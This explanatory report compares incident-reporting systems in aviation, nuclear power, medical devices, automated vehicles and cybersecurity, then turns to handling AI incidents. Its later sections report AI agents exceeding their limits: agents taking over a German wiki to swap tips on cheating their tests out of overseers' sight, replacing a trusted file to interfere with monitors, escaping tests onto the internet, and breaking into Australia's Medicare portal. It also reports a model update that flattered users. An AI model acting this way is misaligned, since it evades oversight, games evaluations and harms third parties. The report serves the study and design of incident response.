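ASRS does not conduct investigations, so a different kind of body investigates accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for these investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. Police, courts and regulators can pursue those questions in separate proceedings.

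The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, can each appoint a representative to take part. The investigators must be independent and have unrestricted access to the evidence. They should publish a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

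In the United States, the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. It was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, until Congress made it fully independent in 1975. Its report on Flight 514, published later that year, listed the FAA's slowness to act among the contributing causes. The board might have found this harder to write if it had still answered to the same department as the FAA.

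The NTSB can enter an accident site, take wreckage for testing, inspect records and compel witnesses to testify. It also relies on the airlines and manufacturers involved, which can join an investigation as "parties" and supply engineers who know the aircraft. They cannot send lawyers or insurers. The parties help establish the facts, but the board alone decides the probable cause. This gives a small agency expertise it could not afford to employ, but it also means working closely with companies that have a stake in the result.

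Several rules keep the investigation separate from lawsuits. US law bars the board's reports from use as evidence in civil claims for damages, although courts can use the factual material that investigators gather. The board cannot release cockpit voice recordings to the public, only transcripts of the relevant parts. It can still criticise individuals. Its report on Flight 514 named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause and explained how unclear procedures had led them to it.

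The board can recommend changes but cannot impose them. It made 14 numbered recommendations after Flight 514. FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974* includes one to make safety advisories from controllers mandatory. The board can also make recommendations before its final report. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1975), a letter sent almost three months before that report, it told the FAA that the approach charts had met the official requirements. The weakness was therefore in the requirements, which allowed a chart's side view to omit altitude limits that appeared on its map.

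By law, the Department of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The NTSB publishes the replies and grades them as acceptable or unacceptable until it closes the recommendation. A regulator can still refuse, but its refusal will be on the public record if the same kind of accident happens again.

### Just culture in European law

In a "just culture", people can admit honest mistakes without punishment but remain accountable for serious misconduct. GAJSC (2025), a US aviation safety group, published a former air traffic manager's account of how this approach encouraged staff to speak up. The European Union has written the idea into law.

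EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, protects staff whose actions and decisions fit their training and experience. It does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Unlike ASRS, it makes many reports compulsory. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report specified events within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to notify the national authority. Staff can report anything else voluntarily.

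The employer must also analyse the event. If it finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results within 30 days of the original report, and should normally finish the analysis within three months. In the European system, unlike ASRS, the people who follow up on a report know who was involved and can ask them questions. Authorities pass the data, without names, to a central European database.

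It also means staff must trust their own employer. The regulation forbids employers to penalise staff on the basis of a report, requires them to adopt internal just culture rules after consulting staff, and gives employees somewhere to complain. Authorities must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learned of only through a report. However, national criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may see gross negligence in an error that colleagues find understandable.

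### Event reports and the INES scale in nuclear power

In nuclear power, companies report events under their own names. US plant operators, known as licensees, must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) soon after certain events. The NRC's rules, as revised in 2000, allowed one hour for a declared emergency and four or eight hours for less urgent events, such as an unplanned reactor shutdown or the loss of a safety function. The NRC publishes these notifications, often while the facts are still uncertain, and a licensee can withdraw one that turns out to be unnecessary.

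A fuller licensee event report followed within 60 days. It had to explain the causes, assess the danger, describe the corrective action and mention earlier similar events at the same plant. Operators could therefore use the early call to give warning, without having to explain an event or draw lessons from it before they understood it.

These reports are too technical for most of the public. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are level 0.

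The rating accounts for harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and the loss of safety layers. In October 1989, a turbine fire at the Vandellòs 1 plant in Spain disabled several safety systems. No radiation escaped, but the event is rated 3 because so little protection remained. INES is less suited to statistics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency warns against using it to compare the safety of different countries. Ratings can also change quickly. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4 and had raised it to 7 a month later.

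### The operators' exchange after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Misleading instruments led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. About 18 months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had made much the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, just as United's warning had never reached the crew of Flight 514.

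US nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO analyses events and shares the lessons with every plant. It also sends teams, which include staff from other companies, to inspect how each plant is run. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators set up a similar worldwide body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

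INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential so that staff will speak openly. It has a good deal of influence because chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and poor results can raise a company's insurance costs. Companies also have a strong reason to worry about safety at the weakest one, since an accident anywhere could turn the public and regulators against all of them. However, confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the inspections are strict enough.

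### Evidence that these systems improve safety

The best evidence is individual hazards that were fixed after somebody reported them, such as the altitude instructions at Las Vegas. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to broader changes. These include the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight, and crew resource management, which is training in teamwork and communication.

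It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". ASRS data can't be used to work it out because reporting is voluntary. A rise in reports of near collisions could mean that there were more near collisions or that more pilots knew about the system. NASA treats its report totals only as a minimum for the number of events that occurred.

Accident rates don't isolate the effect of incident reporting either. The FAA says that crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground have fallen from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. But it attributes much of the drop to ground proximity warning systems, which tell pilots when they are getting too close to terrain. The FAA ordered airlines to install these systems after Flight 514, in the same period that it set up incident reporting, changed its instructions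 to controllers and gave controllers automatic altitude alerts. No comparable group of airlines went without these changes.

Early evaluations of ASRS also came from interested parties. In 1979 its advisory committee, chaired by the head of a business aviation association, called it a proven source of safety benefits but conceded that it had not yet led to significant organisational changes. The FAA's regional directors, whose enforcement work the waiver restricted, said they had learned nothing important from ASRS.

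The effect of shared reports is also hard to isolate in nuclear power. US reactors have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the early 1980s, but INPO began work just as the NRC was imposing new requirements and plants were improving their training and control rooms. Serious accidents are also too rare to show a trend. Shared reports probably helped, since Flight 514 and Three Mile Island each followed a warning that did not reach the people who needed it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

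### The conditions behind these systems

The waiver of penalties works because the FAA can suspend the licences of pilots and controllers, so the prospect of avoiding suspension gives them a reason to report. Licence holders also have common training, so reporters and analysts understand the same technical terms and usually recognise a departure from normal procedure.

Standard equipment makes each lesson more useful because thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft and use the same charts, so one correction can protect all of them. Nuclear plants vary more, but many share major components, and there are few enough operators for one organisation to inspect them all. Having few operators also makes it easier to agree on rules. The FAA describes an advisory committee drawn from the whole aviation community as a major factor in the success of ASRS.

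Investigators depend on physical evidence too. The law requires airliners to carry crash-resistant recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound. Without the voice recorder on Flight 514, investigators would not have known that the crew had discussed the 3,400-foot limit and dismissed it.

These conditions are weaker for small drones, which are cheap and have many owners. A hobbyist may have little training and no flight recorder. In NASA's 2026 set of drone reports, several airline crews describe a near miss with an object that was only "possibly" a drone, and one private pilot could not tell whether the object was a drone or a kite. The pilots could report what they saw, but an investigator would have no operator to question and no second record to compare.

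## Compulsory reporting in medicine, road vehicles and computer security

Medical devices, cars and computer networks have more in common with AI than airliners do, because they come from many makers in many versions and most of their users have no licence that could be taken away. In these fields, governments rely mainly on laws that require companies to report harm.

### Medical devices

A company that sells medical devices in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that one may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses. The company normally has 30 calendar days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days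 to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

The FDA has published reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions since the 1990s in a database called MAUDE, but for years an exemption let manufacturers send summaries of familiar problems to a separate, internal database instead. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019) gives the example of surgical staplers. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public database would have badly underestimated the problem. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old records.

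*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Only 16% described actual harm, while 66% described a hazard. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes by users accounted for 7%, but these events were about four times as likely as the others to hurt someone.

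These figures cover only reported incidents, and the reports come from very few products. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. The hundreds of others may be very safe, but another likely explanation is that their errors go unnoticed. A nurse notices when an infusion pump stops, but when software overlooks a tumour on a scan, nothing appears to have broken, and the doctor may not learn of the error for months, if ever.

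Many medical device reports also arrive late. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within the 30-day limit, but 9% came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Most of the remainder had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time.

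### The US order on automated vehicle crashes

The closest thing to a working incident reporting system for AI covers car crashes. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road.

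The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company has five calendar days to report such a crash if it involved any of the following:

- a death
- a person's transport to hospital for treatment
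- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- the deployment of an airbag
- the towing of a vehicle, if the car had an automated driving system

For automated driving systems, companies must also report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes likely to cause more than $1,000 in property damage, and crashes with less damage in which the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

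The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting them on that ground. The five days begin when the company receives notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost the company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series.

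Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency relaxed this deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It also notes that most companies contacted NHTSA directly about especially noteworthy crashes. A tight deadline for reporting AI incidents would likewise be of little use if nobody were ready to act on the reports.

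The 2025 amendment also added the $1,000 threshold and ended the monthly reports in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report. If several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one now has to file. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

The agency reviewed the order again in 2026 and kept it unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses and independent verification. It argued that near misses would increase the burden and that verification would delay reports it needs while evidence is fresh. The order then named 106 companies, and NHTSA planned to make it a permanent regulation.

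### What the crash reports show

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year. Roughly 5,400 are first reports of crashes involving automated driving systems, 3,700 are first reports involving driver assistance, and the rest are updates.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), by an NHTSA analyst, examines 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. In about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was stationary. In rear-end collisions involving cars and other light vehicles, another vehicle hit the automated one 97% of the time. These figures are favourable to the software but don't show that it was blameless, since a car that stops in an unexpected place can help cause a collision.

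The most recent counts come from an individual's newsletter, a less authoritative source. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted more than 2,700 reports from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox since 2021, and 43 crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis from July 2025 to September 2026.

### Why crash counts cannot rank companies

Those totals don't account for distance driven, so they can't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are the safest. Suppose company A reports 200 crashes in a year and company B reports 20. If A's cars drove 100 million miles and B's drove 2 million, A had two crashes per million miles and B had ten.

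The denominator problem is that calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven, and NHTSA's order collects only the first. On *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, NHTSA warns that companies do not have to submit how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026 NHTSA refused to add mileage because it regards the order as an early warning of defects, not as a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can still request mileage when it investigates a company.

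The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tried to calculate crash rates. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo was the only company that volunteered its driverless mileage. The researchers took reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of redundant records. They then discarded cases in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes.

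The researchers then had to make the crashes comparable with those of human drivers, who often don't report a scraped bumper to the police. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

Dividing Waymo's miles by its crashes gives one crash every 780,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis of 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's robotaxis therefore seem to crash about 14 times as often per mile as Waymo's.

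However, the two figures cover different sets of crashes. Waymo's 64 are only those serious enough for a police report, while Tesla's 14 are all that it reported to NHTSA. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* mentions minor injuries in two of them and only property damage in the latest five. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were also serious enough for a police report, it had about three, or one every 260,000 miles, and its crash rate would be about three times Waymo's rather than 14 times. This is only an illustration, because with so few crashes, one more would raise Tesla's rate by a third.

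| | Waymo | Tesla (Austin) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes in the figures above | 64 | 14 |
| Miles driven | About 50 million | About 800,000 (estimate) |
| Miles per crash, as counted | 780,000 | 57,000 |
| Miles per crash serious enough for the police | 780,000 | 260,000 (if the 22% share applies) |

A company's overall rate also depends partly on which cities it serves. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco.

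The number of reported driver-assistance crashes also depends on how much data the manufacturer receives. Some cars send data to their maker within moments of a crash, while others send little, and the maker may never hear of the crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. Ranking manufacturers by raw count would therefore penalise those that monitor their products best.

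### Cruise and the missing half of a crash report

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which its staff already knew about.

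California's motor vehicle department learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software behaved after a collision. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

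The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage. The early reports also omitted the part of the event that mattered most for safety. Another driver largely caused the first collision, but the car's software made it pull over with a person underneath, and readers of those reports would have had no reason to look for that.

### Staged reports in computer security

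A company that has just discovered an intruder on its network knows very little about what happened. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, therefore divides the report into stages. It applies to significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation must send:

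- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with a first assessment of severity and any technical traces that others could search for
- a final report within one month of that notification, covering the likely root cause, the effects and the measures taken

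If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation sends a progress report and has a month after dealing with the incident to finish its reporting. US nuclear operators similarly make a quick telephone call and later submit a written analysis.

Under NIS2, the national authority or response team must reply, within 24 hours if possible, to an organisation that reports an incident, and offer practical advice if the organisation wants it. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline.

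The United States set similar deadlines in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Operators of critical infrastructure would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, estimating that it would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce some 210,000 reports by 2033. The agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

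NHTSA's crash order took effect in 2021 without this delay. The agency used its existing powers to demand information from a short list of companies. A regulator with equivalent powers over AI developers could do the same to get incident reports quickly.

### Missing reports

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

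This figure mostly concerns doctors and other health workers, whose reporting is voluntary in many countries, so it should not be applied directly to companies with a legal duty to report. It does show how many reactions a company may never hear about. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon et al., 2023) examines why health workers don't report. Two of the most common reasons were believing that only serious reactions need reporting and putting the task off.

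In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals four years later.

The FBI spent months inside the network of the Hive ransomware gang and could see who its victims were. In January 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement. Human drivers report more often, but IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes, and a third of injury crashes, go unreported.

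These rates come from different methods and shouldn't be averaged. In each case, though, measuring how many events went unreported required an independent count, and no such count exists for AI incidents. A developer's legal duty to report also does little for failures that only its customers see. A chatbot developer is in much the same position here as a carmaker whose cars don't send it data.

### Duplicate, thin and unread reports

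Compulsory reporting creates duplicates because the manufacturer, the software developer and the operator may all know about the same event. NHTSA found that duplicate crash reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. It generally requires only one company to report, and it now gives matching reports a shared incident number. The matching fails when a detail such as the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

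In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices from the FDA's MAUDE database. They judged that AI might have contributed to the events in 108 reports, but 148 contained too little information to tell. Collecting more reports would not solve this problem unless manufacturers also described events in more detail.

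Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the most useful part of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ask what the public can learn from such redacted records.

The narratives matter because the standard fields can mislead. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which, according to the narratives, a remote human operator was driving. Tesla marked its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two of them it did not record a remote operator in the relevant field. An analyst who used only the fields would have wrongly concluded that the software was driving in those two crashes.

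Agencies also need staff to read the reports. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. NHTSA receives far fewer, and expects to spend about 15 minutes on each of three-quarters of them and an average of two hours on each of the rest. That comes to 6,582 hours a year, or roughly three full-time analysts, before any investigation begins.

This modest effort can still lead to a repair. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026, after NHTSA identified 16 crashes in Texas. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them, and one crash caused a minor injury. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

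Other failures never enter the crash data. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions, so the crash order did not apply. The company issued a software recall in December 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked.

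## Detecting an incident, stopping it and telling those affected

Reporting deadlines in medicine, road safety and computer security mostly start when a company learns that something has gone wrong. A company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed, and harm may continue for weeks before it notices.

The October 2026 guide from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, from preparation to public disclosure. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that only use such agents can follow them too.

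| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
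| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The technical controls amount to giving agents only the access they need, watching their connections and being able to cut them off quickly, on the assumption that agents will often find and use any mistake in the set-up.

### Severity scores, drills and a place to send warnings

The agencies want developers to decide in advance how they will recognise a control incident or a near miss and how they will score its severity. A score is most useful when each level has an action attached. For example, a developer could use three levels:

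- If an agent tries a blocked connection, an engineer reviews it the next working day.
- If an agent reaches the internet without permission, the person on call pauses that test.
- If an agent acts on another organisation's system, the developer stops every test of that model and telephones the victim.

On this scale, OpenAI would have paused a test in late May, when its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission.

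No common severity scale exists yet. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, and Sidhu and colleagues note that without a standard classification it is hard to compare how different companies sort their alerts. The agencies suggest that severity should depend on what the agent did as well as on the damage, which matters in the first hours because staff can often see the action but not yet its effects.

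Drills test whether people can use the plan. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US non-profit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Participants can discover through such an exercise that nobody knows who may halt a test at night. Developers also need to rehearse on real equipment to find out whether the off switch works. The agencies recommend that drills cover recovery and reporting as well as detection and response.

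Developers also need a way for outsiders to report incidents, because a victim may hold the only proof that one occurred. Someone who finds an unfamiliar agent on a server needs to know where to send the evidence, and the person who receives it must be able to check whether the agent belongs to the developer.

### Why automated monitors are not enough

Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers monitor their systems in layers. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs. Slower, more thorough software re-examines whatever the filters flag. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the filters could not recognise at the time.

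Companies have to automate detection because of the scale, but automation produces false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and ten go seriously wrong. Its monitor catches all ten but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Staff would receive about 1,010 alerts a day, about 1,000 of them false. If the developer makes the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will probably miss some of the ten.

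Even good monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, 38.3% of which were reported by people rather than automated monitors. These were failures in running services, so the share could be quite different for agents that exceed their limits. The figure also excludes incidents that nobody noticed.

People can notice things that a provider's data do not contain. If a hospital's AI model ranks a patient too low, the answer may look ordinary in the provider's logs, and only someone who has seen the patient can tell that it is wrong. Slow effects spread over many people may go unnoticed until those people complain.

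During May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. They used it to exchange tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of new posts at roughly 17,000. Although the evidence was on the public internet, the activity went undetected until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two outside researchers then found it by searching the web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

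It is uncertain whether this was a failure of OpenAI's monitoring, as The Next Web claims. Nolan relays a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it found out. If staff knew before the researchers did, the main failure was in what the company did with the information, and a better monitor would not have fixed it.

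The fourth federal practice is to test and protect the monitors. A developer could replay the records of a past incident and check that the monitors raise an alarm. The monitors need protection because agents can interfere with the systems around them, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they replaced a trusted file.

### Deciding to stop a test

When an alarm proves real, staff have to stop the activity that triggered it and save the evidence at the same time. These goals can conflict, because switching off a machine may erase records that investigators will need.

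The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded quickly to an incident in July. It was testing models from OpenAI and another developer on simulated computer networks, and had given the models internet access to make the conditions more like a real attack. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, reports that the tests began on 25 July and that security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

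Stopping a test is much easier to justify than stopping a product, because no customers depend on a test. A false alarm would have wasted some of AISI's time and computing power. Pausing OpenAI's test after the alert of 27 June would likewise have done very little harm compared with the break-in that followed. But tests of hacking ability are full of behaviour that looks alarming, and a rule to stop at every alert would make them impossible to run. The severity levels therefore have to distinguish an attack on a practice target from an attack on anything else.

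The agencies suggest that developers write down how they intend to respond to particular scenarios and automate those responses where they can. With an automatic stop, a tired engineer does not have to decide at night whether to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment.

Staff also need to know how far an incident extends to decide what to stop. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that existing security methods may not show this for AI incidents, and that an organisation may then suspend its whole system when a smaller step would have been enough. Its guidance proposes assessing AI systems on how well operators can observe and contain them.

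### Correcting a model that people already use

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams described what a developer could do if a model proved dangerous after release. They wrote before AI agents were common, and were concerned that people would find abilities in a released model that the developer's tests had missed. The developer can restrict some users, restrict what the model does, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model.

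Restricting users means blocking certain accounts or limiting how much they can do. This works well when a few people are misusing a model, and it lets everyone else keep using it. The people harmed are mostly those whose legitimate work looks like misuse, such as a security researcher who loses access halfway through a job. Restrictions do not help with a fault that any user can trigger.

For that kind of fault, a developer can restrict functions. If a chatbot occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, the developer could block medical questions or limit it to general information. People who were getting useful answers about their health would lose them, and if a clinic had built the chatbot into its own service, that service might stop working.

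A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Users keep a working product, but they get back the older version's faults. A business that has adapted its software to the new version may have to undo that work without notice. A rollback does not help if the earlier versions have the same flaw.

Withdrawing the model is the surest way to stop the harm, but it also disrupts users the most. A hospital that relies on the model to rank patients would have to go back to ranking them by hand, perhaps with fewer staff than before. Some users would switch to another company's model, which might be no safer. The developer would also lose income, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence even while the harm continues.

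O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommended that developers establish with their customers in advance that they may take such steps. A hospital that knows it could lose access to its model overnight has good reason to keep a manual procedure ready. These options all depend on the developer controlling access to the model, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

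### Checks before restarting

The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its tests within two days of the 5 July alarm, and its agents were soon on the internet again. Closing the route that agents used last time isn't enough if they still have a reason to look for another one. Developers should also find out why the agents left the test, then try to reproduce the behavior under safe conditions. The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls beforehand, but using AI attackers only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

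Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August called for different checks. In the British test, AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack and had placed several systems off limits, but it had not told them how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

The other incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one. Somebody needed to check the connection itself, because clearer instructions would still have described the network wrongly. Irregular paused its tests and added safeguards.

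In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a cautious way to continue testing, but an agent's behaviour without internet access may not show what it would do with it.

### Telling the victim, the government and the public

The last three practices have different audiences. The people affected usually need to hear about the incident first, because they can change passwords, check their records and close the weakness. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal report to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

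A company's warning can fail to reach the right people even after it is sent. Services Australia, a government agency, runs an online statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

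OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" but also explained that an OpenAI model had entered the system, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They started testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

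OpenAI's wording and choice of address probably slowed the response. A vulnerability report normally warns of a possible break-in, but here an intruder had already got in and the agency needed to find out what had been taken. Telephoning Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre would have been a better first step. The agency could also have checked its inbox more often, but its delay was short compared with OpenAI's.

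*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. If such a rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 13 August, four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and its discovery on 12 August, because the 24 hours start only then.

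When several companies are involved, there is also no settled answer to who should contact whom. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for further work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

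### Delays in the cases of 2026

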